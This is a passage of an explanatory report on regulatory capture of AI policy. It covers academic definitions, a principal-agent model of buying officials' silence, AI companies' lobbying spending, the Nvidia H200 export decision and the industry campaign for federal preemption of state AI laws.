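# How Frontier AI Companies Influence the Officials Who Oversee Them

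## What capture means and how to recognise it

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments write rules for these companies, and some of the same governments buy from them and ask their staff for advice. The companies lobby officials, hire them, send them draft laws and pay for election campaigns. For decades before AI companies mattered much to governments, economists and political scientists debated whether similar contact with railways, airlines and drug makers distorted public decisions.

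Citizens who worry about what a new model might do cannot inspect it. The legislators and head of government they elect cannot inspect it either, so they give an official the job of overseeing the company that built it. Each step in this chain pairs a principal, who sets a task, with an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about it than the principal does. ("Agent" here does not mean an AI agent.) The official is both the agent of the legislature and the principal of the company.

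Officials know less about AI models than the companies they oversee, and legislators and voters know less still. The company knows what went into a model, how it behaved in internal tests and roughly what a proposed rule would cost to obey. The official knows what the company reports, plus whatever the government's own testers can find out. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), one expert pointed to how little OpenAI had published about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. Another, a former congressional staffer, compared debating AI companies on technical detail to debating the military about its own statistics, since the military has more of them and can always produce new ones. An official who must rely on the company's word for what is feasible may remain the nominal principal, the party formally in charge, while the company decides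 the matter in practice.

Dependence of this sort makes capture easier, but scholars mean something narrower by the word.

### From Stigler to a stricter definition

The modern debate starts with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treated regulation as a good with a demand and a supply. Industries want it because the state can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping competitors out. Politicians supply it, and relatively small groups obtain it because a firm with a lot at stake will organise when a million consumers with a few dollars each at stake will not. Stigler concluded that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the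 article, although readers now nearly equate his theory with capture.

Stigler also held that one should deduce the true purpose of a law from its actual effects. This method is unreliable because almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so an analyst can nearly always find a beneficiary. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the example of the US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi took their silence as a sign that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support for the rule or the difficulty of changing anything in Washington would produce the same silence.

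Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture more strictly, as the result or process by which regulation, in its text or its application, moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore define the public interest in a way that a critic could in principle refute, and show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common mistake.

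A letter from 1892 is an example of evidence that fails the standard. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railways. Olney wrote that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is a forecast by a man with a stake in the matter, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways had captured one of the first national regulators. To prove capture, a historian would have to show what the commission went on to decide, and why.

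Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. They add a form that Stigler did not have in mind, corrosive capture, in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture most worried the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues, a majority of whom feared that AI regulation would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed the classic worry that big companies would use rules to shut out small ones, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers were not currently seeking such barriers, because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other said that the idea did not apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars.

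Writers who oppose new AI laws still draw on the classic version. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the largest technology companies are likely to shape any statute meant to constrain them, and that courts applying general law would do better. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also argues against a central regulator, partly on grounds of political economy, and proposes that the government license private bodies to certify companies that opt in. The danger these writers describe is real, but doing less is not necessarily the safe choice, because corrosive capture consists of persuading officials to do less, and a company that wants no law can cite the risk of capture as its reason. Private overseers do not remove the problem either. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a similar proposal, concedes that private regulators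 who sell their services to AI companies might help them cheat on the government's goals.

The hardest term in the definition is "the public interest". In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency with a clear mandate, but it helps much less where officials are still deciding whether to have a statute, as they have been for much of AI policy. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation ought to achieve and collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The goals included both innovation and privacy, and a decision that serves one can easily seem to sacrifice the other.

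The definition rightly excludes ordinary consultation. Officials who wrote AI rules without talking to the people who build AI would write bad ones, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. It is not capture when a company persuades a ministry to drop an unworkable reporting rule and the public is better off, or when a ministry makes a mistake that no company influenced. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) contrasts a more optimistic strand of research on closeness between regulators and industry with the suspicion of the 1970s consumer movement, whose members saw the US Food and Drug Administration as the industry's puppet.

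In practice, consultation and capture often occur together. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials it had hired. They gave lawmakers useful expertise on cybercrime, but also made points that suited their employer. Whether this was consultation or capture depends on what the lawmakers did with the testimony, not on who attended the hearing.

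### What it costs to keep an official quiet

Economists have a model of how a company might buy an official's silence. Jean Tirole set out the general version in 1986, with a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent at the bottom. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) applied it to Congress, a regulatory agency and a regulated firm. The firm knows something that Congress does not. The agency sometimes finds it out, and can then tell Congress or claim to have found nothing. If it tells Congress, Congress tightens the terms and the firm loses money, so the firm will pay for silence, up to a limit. To prevent this, Congress has to make honesty worth more to the official than the most the firm could offer.

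Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official learns something damaging about a company's model, and that the company gains 100 if the official stays silent. Bribery is a crime, so the company has to offer favours indirectly. These are worth less to the official than they cost the company, and they carry a risk of exposure. If each unit of benefit to the official costs the company 2, the company can offer at most 50 without losing on the deal. To match that offer, honesty must be worth at least 50 to the official, counting salary, prospects and the fear of punishment.

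Suppose the company offers a job in two years' time. It needs people who understand government anyway, so part of the salary buys real work, and nothing about the offer is illegal on its face. If the cost of delivering a unit of benefit falls to 1.25, the most the company can offer rises to 100 divided by 1.25, or 80. The government must then make honesty worth 60 per cent more to the official, even though the official is no greedier and the secret is no more valuable. A shared investment can have the same effect. An official who owns one per cent of the company gains roughly 1 from staying silent even if nobody ever approaches them, which is why ethics waivers, which let officials work on matters that affect their own finances, deserve attention.

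A government can respond by raising the reward for honesty or by shrinking what the company has at stake. Laffont and Tirole find that the possibility of capture pushes regulation towards smaller stakes. In the example, if the rules make silence worth only 40 to the company, and the company must spend 2 to give the official 1 unit of benefit, a reward of 20 is enough to keep the official honest. They also find that the threat of capture leads to weaker incentive schemes, in which a firm keeps less of what it saves by cutting costs. The firm then has less to hide from Congress, but it also has less reason to become efficient.

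*The politics of government decision-making*, an earlier version of the paper, rejects in its summary Stigler's idea that regulation goes to whichever group would pay the most for it. It argues that a group has more power when its interest lies in inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by the gap between what the industry knows and what Congress knows. A company that wants a fact known can publish it, so it needs a friendly official only when it wants the fact kept back. For AI, this suggests giving at least as much attention to what companies would prefer legislators not to learn as to what they spend on lobbying.

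The model applies to AI only with several limits. The prize in AI may be unusually large. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in AI regulation, warns that if being first to market is valuable enough, companies' rewards to regulators could outweigh anything a government might offer, though it does not model this. In the example, the 100 could become 1,000. The model also assumes that the official has learned something worth suppressing, which may not be true of an official without the staff or access to examine a frontier model. Finally, Carpenter and Moss count what they call implicit bribes as only one mechanism among several. A regulator may also back down because the industry threatens legal or political retaliation. In what they call cultural capture, officials come to see the industry's problems as the industry does, after years of meetings and without noticing the change.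 The company then need not offer anything for an official's silence, because the official sincerely believes there is nothing to report.

### Two attempts to map influence on AI policy

In an earlier study, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with people from the US Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them in Europe. They showed each interviewee a table of 15 mechanisms by which industry can influence policy, then asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss at all, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, meaning ordinary lobbying through meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through industry-funded academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. Donations and gifts came up in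 only four.

These counts reflect what well-placed people noticed in early 2024 when prompted with a list. The researchers excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, which avoids one bias but leaves out the people who know best what the companies were trying to do. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many disliked how much influence it had.

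*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on news coverage instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and built a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, the revolving door (people moving between government posts and the companies those posts deal with), evading existing law and shaping public debate. They then applied the list to 100 articles. Of these, 25 came from a random draw of stories the experts had collected, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

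The total is less reliable than it appears. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, and their choices did not overlap at all for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on, which is reasonable but makes the final number depend heavily on those discussions. The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-collected stories but 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Birhane and colleagues say they deliberately chose stories about regulation and capture for the hand-collected set, so high rates there were to be expected.

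A deeper problem is what counts as an instance. Lobbying adds the same amount to the total whether or not it succeeds. Disregard for existing laws is on the list, yet a company can break privacy law without influencing any official. The list also includes "government adopting industry framing", which covers a minister who repeats an argument a company supplied, but may also cover one who reached the same view independently. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address causal effects on regulatory outcomes, and even a perfect count of attempts at influence would not show whether they changed any decision. Their list is still a useful guide to where to look, and their tally of arguments shows what officials were hearing. The most common argument, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

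### Four questions for a single case

Finding that out means taking decisions one at a time. Four questions, adapted from the standards of Carpenter and Moss, do most of the work:

1. What did the company ask for?
2. What did officials do?
3. Who argued the opposite and was heard?
4. What would probably have happened anyway?

The first answer should come, where possible, from a document that predates the decision, such as a letter or a draft bill. Companies can later claim credit for things they never sought, and critics can repeat Stigler's mistake of inferring a request from the result. The second answer should describe the decision as it took effect, including any later retreat or failure to enforce it, since corrosive capture often happens after the announcement.

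The third question is a proxy for the public interest, which people rarely agree on how to define. It is easier to establish whether legislators took evidence from safety researchers, unions or smaller firms, and whether they changed anything in response. The proxy is imperfect because a hearing can be a formality, and because the loudest opponent of one AI company is sometimes another AI company. In that case, a defeat for the first may be a victory for the second and little evidence that the public interest was served.

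Most allegations fail on the last question. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications regulator that made a series of industry-friendly decisions. Just over a year later, a commissioner who had cast a pivotal vote left to become a vice-president at Comcast, one of the companies it regulated. Capture is plausible here. But if the commissioner had favoured light regulation throughout a long career, the votes would probably have been the same with no job in prospect, and the company may have offered the job because of those views. If the commissioner had instead argued for stricter regulation until talks with the company began, the case for capture would be much stronger. An official's recorded position before the company arrived is often the best evidence available. For AI, one also has to ask what other pressures were at work. For example, companies tell legislators that regulation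 would give China the lead, but a legislator who won office promising to beat China would already have had that concern.

The answers will usually show how likely capture is, not prove it or rule it out. The case for capture is strong when officials granted a specific company request that they had previously opposed, and nobody on the other side got a serious hearing. If officials already wanted to do what the company asked, the company may have had almost no influence, however much it spent. A refusal is evidence against capture, though the company may be getting its way on other issues. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word capture for policy that moves towards the industry's interests consistently or repeatedly, so a single decision, however bad, does not meet their definition.

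## Lobbying in Washington and the sale of Nvidia chips to China

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies, and the lobbying firms they hire, to report to Congress every quarter. These public reports show how much was spent, but they give only limited information about a company's aims. They are of little help in understanding one of the largest AI decisions of recent years, the Trump administration's permission in December 2025 for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Nvidia is not a frontier AI company, but it designs the chips that most of those companies depend on, and its lobbying affects who can train frontier models. Anthropic has argued against selling advanced chips to China.

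### What a lobbying report contains

Nvidia's own lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 is a fair example. The company reported $1.29 million in expenses (Nvidia, 2026). Under trade, it listed the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the annual defence bill and the export control rules. On these issues, its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and three policy offices that serve the president. Four of the five lobbyists had held government posts. One had been an assistant secretary of homeland security, and another had worked for the US Trade Representative and then in the White House.

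The report covers trade and four other subjects, including energy and defence, and Nvidia did not have to divide the $1.29 million among them. It also did not have to name the officials, give the dates of the meetings or state its position on any bill. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that readers cannot tell from a listed topic whether the company supports or opposes it. For example, Nvidia listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, early in 2026, and Anthropic listed the act's export controls in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, which relays The Verge's reading of the filings. A reader could not tell from the two reports alone that the companies disagree about such controls.

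Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is not among the five lobbyists. The law counts an employee as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying over a quarter, which is hard to do while running Nvidia. A chief executive can therefore meet with the president repeatedly without being listed as a lobbyist in the disclosures.

### The sums

The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars, as each company reported them in its own name.

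| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 3.0 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.9 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| Google (Alphabet) | – | 13.1 | about 6.5 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | – | 9.4 | about 5 | usually over 2 |
| Meta | – | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |

Most of the 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Anthropic's comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) repeats the Financial Times's half-year figures for the two labs, and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* does the same for Google and Microsoft. For the third quarter, Infobae took the figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia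 from their filings, and Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

The lobbying figures that can be checked are mostly consistent. PowerMap Research (2026), a source of uncertain quality, puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1.76 million, and the four quarterly reports listed by Ithildin, an anonymous website, add up to exactly that amount. Nvidia's filing for the first quarter of 2026, plus $1.25 million for the second, matches the amount in the table. The sources disagree only on Anthropic's first year, 2023, for which PowerMap Research gives $280,000 and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000. On either figure, Anthropic spent more in each quarter of 2026 than in 2023 and 2024 combined.

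The larger companies spend much more on lobbying. Meta, for example, spent slightly more in the third quarter of 2026 than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined, though some of its lobbying has little to do with frontier models.

Those three companies' filings for the quarter add up to $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), draws on the same round of disclosures but puts the quarter at about $7.5 million and the total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but this cannot be right, because those methods determine each company's reported figure and cannot make the three reported figures add up to a higher total.

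More likely, POGO also counted the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately for the same clients. Those fees are large enough to explain the difference. Ithildin's total for OpenAI from late 2023 to the end of 2025 is $5.01 million from the company's own reports and $6.95 million with three outside firms included. Congress.wiki lists $320,000 that one such firm, the Nickles Group, reported for Nvidia over four filings. Infobae's annual totals for Nvidia are also higher than the company's own, with $6 million for 2025 compared with $4.9 million. However, a company's own expenses should already include its payments to outside firms, so adding both may count some dollars twice, and the lower sum is safer to quote.

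Nvidia reported spending $40,000 more on lobbying than Anthropic in the third quarter, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the law lets companies choose how to define lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which covers contacts with federal officials and the work of preparing for them. Nvidia uses the definition in section 162(e) of the tax code. Congress allows this because businesses cannot deduct lobbying costs and so already have to calculate them for their taxes. The tax definition also includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public about legislation, but it covers fewer executive branch officials.

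Many other groups also lobby on AI, and some oppose the companies. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members fear what AI will do to music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government. Groups concerned with civil rights or AI risk have much less money, and their lobbying budgets are typically in the low six figures, according to Truthout. Election spending is larger still. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterms.

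### What the money might buy

The simplest theory treats lobbying as a purchase, just as Laffont and Tirole's model treats an official's silence as something a company can buy. If lobbying usually worked this way, results should follow spending fairly closely, and Meta should get its way far more often than Anthropic.

Most lobbyists would say they buy access. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, told Fortune (2026) that companies want friends in Washington who will listen to them. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Officials may not agree with the lobbyists they meet, but an official who hears one side weekly and the other once a year will probably know the first side's arguments better.

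Access to officials is most valuable where one person can make the decision. In *Tariffs Don't Drain the Swamp*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument about import taxes. Officials now set many of these taxes and grant many of the exemptions at their own discretion, so companies have reason to hire lobbyists who know those officials. One lobbying firm with close ties to the administration reported more than $88 million in revenue for 2025, a record under the disclosure law. Export licences for chips also depend on decisions by the Commerce Department and, when he takes an interest, the president.

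The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed another account in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). A member of Congress cares about many issues but has the time and staff to work on only a few. A lobbyist who provides analysis, draft wording and a count of likely votes makes it easier to work on one of those issues, so the member does more about it without changing his or her opinion. The theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them, which would make little sense if they were trying to buy votes. It also suggests that a company could change what Congress does without changing any member's views. This kind of help should be especially useful on AI, because few congressional offices have their own technical staff.

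These accounts are hard to tell apart from the outside because lobbying produces meetings and invoices under all of them. Researchers can, however, measure whether the side with more resources tends to win. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over several years for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak relation between resources and outcomes. Policy changed little on most issues. Rich organisations often faced each other, and existing policy reflected earlier contests, which gave its defenders an advantage.

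The finding should ease fears that companies can simply buy new laws, but it is less reassuring for AI. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so a company that wants none is defending the status quo and succeeds if nothing passes. Some of the industry does want preemption, a federal law that would override state rules, and on that issue its opponents have the advantage. According to PYMNTS, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the current lobbying is as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

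### What companies put in writing

Before a federal agency issues a binding rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments and consider them. Some scholars suspect that regulated companies use this process for what the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit.

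Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this suspicion in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They collected 40 dockets (the public files of proposed rules or requests for information) from ten federal agencies. All the dockets dealt with AI and had led to some government response. Of the 13,698 comments, the researchers kept 2,664 after removing copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals. They then used a language model to extract the sources that the comments cited. About four in five of its extractions were right when checked against 101 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand.

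Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, which suggests that companies were not flooding the agencies with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, whose citations were usually to websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms leave the legal argument to their associations.

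Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often either. Just over half of all commenters did so at least once, and 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Civil society groups made up the largest share of the 38, with 13, followed by businesses, with ten. However, 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities, a difference the researchers suggest studying further.

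Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. This conclusion is fair but limited, because citation counts measure how well a comment documents its claims, not how much it influences the reader. A company's most persuasive contribution may be an uncited statement about its own models or costs. The business category also includes many firms that do not build frontier models. Tran and colleagues had no outcomes to compare the comments with, because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule.

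Tran and colleagues review studies of other fields, which reach mixed conclusions about how much comments influence rules. Early work found little sign that business comments had disproportionate weight, but later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did sway final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which leaves a record that will stand up in court. A company that wants a particular decision may do better to approach the person who makes it than to submit a comment.

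### The H200 decision

For years the US government barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the lost sales at an estimated $50 billion, and Nvidia wanted the Chinese market back. According to Quiver Quantitative's summary, the company's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 lists $1.46 million in expenses and mentions export controls and the Chip Security Act, without giving a position on either. Reports for that quarter were due in January, after the administration had already decided whether to allow the sales.

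*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes months of lobbying by Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with President Trump. In early December he met Trump and, separately, a group of Republican senators. The Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* reports that some of the senators called the discussion productive, but John Kennedy of Louisiana remained sceptical on national security grounds. The same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers.

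The concession was large on paper. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released in November 2026 by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. The total includes chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, so the new policy did not benefit Nvidia alone.

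However, none of the approved chips had shipped as of May, five months after Nvidia got permission, and the company has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China. The permission is what matters for judging Nvidia's influence, since the company had asked the government for it, but deliveries matter more for judging harm.

Anthropic opposed the sales. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called publicly for tighter chip controls on China since January 2025, well before the H200 decision. He argued on national security grounds, but Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI developers and gains if they have fewer chips, so its opposition is no more reliable a guide to the public interest than Nvidia's support. Democrats opposed the sales too. Republican senators held their meeting with Huang behind closed doors and without Democrats, who called for him to testify in public instead. He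 had not done so by the end of November 2026. The record contains no evidence that opponents of the sales had an audience with the president comparable to Huang's.

The administration's earlier conduct suggests that Huang made a difference to Trump's decision to allow the sales. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules, and it reversed course that summer after Huang took the matter to Trump. This reversal is some evidence of capture. But some officials believed, as Nvidia argued, that Chinese developers would be slower to build their own chip industry if they could buy American chips. Huang may have persuaded these officials, or he may only have helped people who already agreed with him, as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

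Nvidia's disclosed lobbying spending explains very little. In 2025 it was less than a fifth of Meta's, and it covered many issues besides China. If Huang changed the decision, he probably did so through personal access to a president with wide discretion over exports, and the disclosure law covers almost none of that.

One enforcement case may also show Nvidia's influence, though the evidence is less clear. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips. According to Times reporting recounted by Lau and colleagues, the agents worked on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Nvidia may have got the Commerce Department to leave a rule unenforced, but the transfer might equally be an escalation, since the Justice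 Department prosecutes crimes. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats have opened a separate inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, affected his decisions.

The government became stricter in November 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Members of Congress from both parties worked to attach chip controls to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act contains a permanent ban on selling China the most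 advanced chips or letting it use them remotely.

These measures are weaker evidence against capture than they would have been a year earlier, because they came after Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and during a scandal. In late October the Times had reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation, and Huang resigned on 12 November. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and the board had done so by 23 November.

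In this case the president lobbied the company. His pressure may not have decided the matter, because Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left, which gave its directors another reason to relent. But the episode shows how much Trump wanted Huang in charge of a company whose exports his administration licenses. An official who wants an executive in place that much will find it hard to refuse the executive's requests on their merits. The episode also makes Huang's influence in December 2025 more plausible, although Trump's attachment to him may have grown in the year between.

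Senior Democratic senators have asked why the president intervened, and their party promises to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership when it takes control of Congress in January. Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

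## The campaign to stop states from regulating AI

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most American rules written specifically for AI come from the states. Several frontier AI companies want Congress to override those rules, and told the Trump administration so in March 2025. By December 2026 Congress had not done so, although the administration had spent much of that time trying to restrain the states on its own.

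### What the companies requested

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. According to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the office asked how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. That wording favored answers that called for lighter regulation. The office received more than 10,000 comments.

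In OpenAI's submission of 13 March, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal partnership in which companies would keep the government informed about the risks and abilities of their models. In return, they would get an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, as an example of such rules. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress can preempt state laws.

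The government would have gained little from this. Lehane offered no binding federal rules to replace the state ones, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI and most other leading companies had already agreed to voluntary testing under President Biden.

Google also wanted federal law to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", but it asked for a national framework in their place. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* has since suggested a federal regulatory organisation for the most advanced models, with existing law covering ordinary products such as chatbots. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta's submission emphasised a different worry, that the administration itself might restrict the company.

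Anthropic (2025) did not ask for preemption. It wanted the government to build up its own capacity to test powerful models, and said developers should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. In July, Anthropic said it would prefer a single national standard, but it called a ten-year ban on state laws "too blunt an instrument" and opposed stopping states from regulating AI while the federal government did nothing. It later drafted its own bill.

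### The Action Plan, point by point

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July. The table compares it with the two submissions.

| Subject | OpenAI, March | Anthropic, March | Action Plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security | No request | Less AI funding for states with "burdensome" rules; a review of state rules by the Federal Communications Commission |
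| Testing | Voluntary, through one office in the Commerce Department | Keep the AI Safety Institute; build government testing teams | Testing with developers, led by the renamed institute |
| Foreign models | Check for back doors and malign influence | Test any powerful model, foreign or domestic | Check for back doors and malign influence |
| Chip exports | Keep three tiers of countries, with more in the freest tier | Control the H20; fund enforcement | Stricter enforcement; packages of American AI for allies |
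| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works | No request | Nothing |
| Data centres and power | Exemptions from environmental review; loans and tax credits | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027; use of federal land | Exemptions from environmental review; use of federal land |
| Government use | Faster security approval; custom models for national security | AI tools wherever staff process text, images, audio or video | Access for all staff whose work could benefit |

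The resemblance is strong in places. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's own. But companies have an interest in claiming such a match, and with 10,000 comments on file, almost any recommendation would match somebody's.

The matches on energy very probably arose independently. Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025 and created a National Energy Dominance Council in February, weeks before the companies sent their submissions. The administration's hostility to regulation also predated the submissions. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January in an executive order about removing barriers to AI, and Vice President Vance attacked onerous regulation at a summit in Paris in February. Lehane quoted both men on the first page of his submission, so the company was echoing the administration on regulation.

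Many others also wanted preemption, which Just Security found was one of the main themes in submissions from industry, universities and civil society, though Anthropic's was an exception. Officials would have read the same request many times even without OpenAI's submission. In TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the lack of a unified approach ineffective and duplicative.

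The wording matches most closely on foreign models. Lehane asked the government to check them for "back doors or malign influence", and the White House gave the renamed institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, almost exactly that task. Officials may have borrowed the phrase, but they routinely describe Chinese technology in these terms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington that January with a strong, freely available model.

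The White House also did not grant several requests. It did not address copyright, to which Lehane had devoted a section, or adopt the tiers for chip exports. Anthropic had asked for controls on the H20, but the administration had just decided to allow its sale. Anthropic also regretted that the plan did little to make developers report publicly on their safety testing.

The plan gave OpenAI and Google much less than they wanted on state laws. Officials proposed limiting funding for states with burdensome rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent" ones. They did not ask Congress for a preemption law; the Senate had rejected one three weeks earlier.

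### Two refusals in Congress

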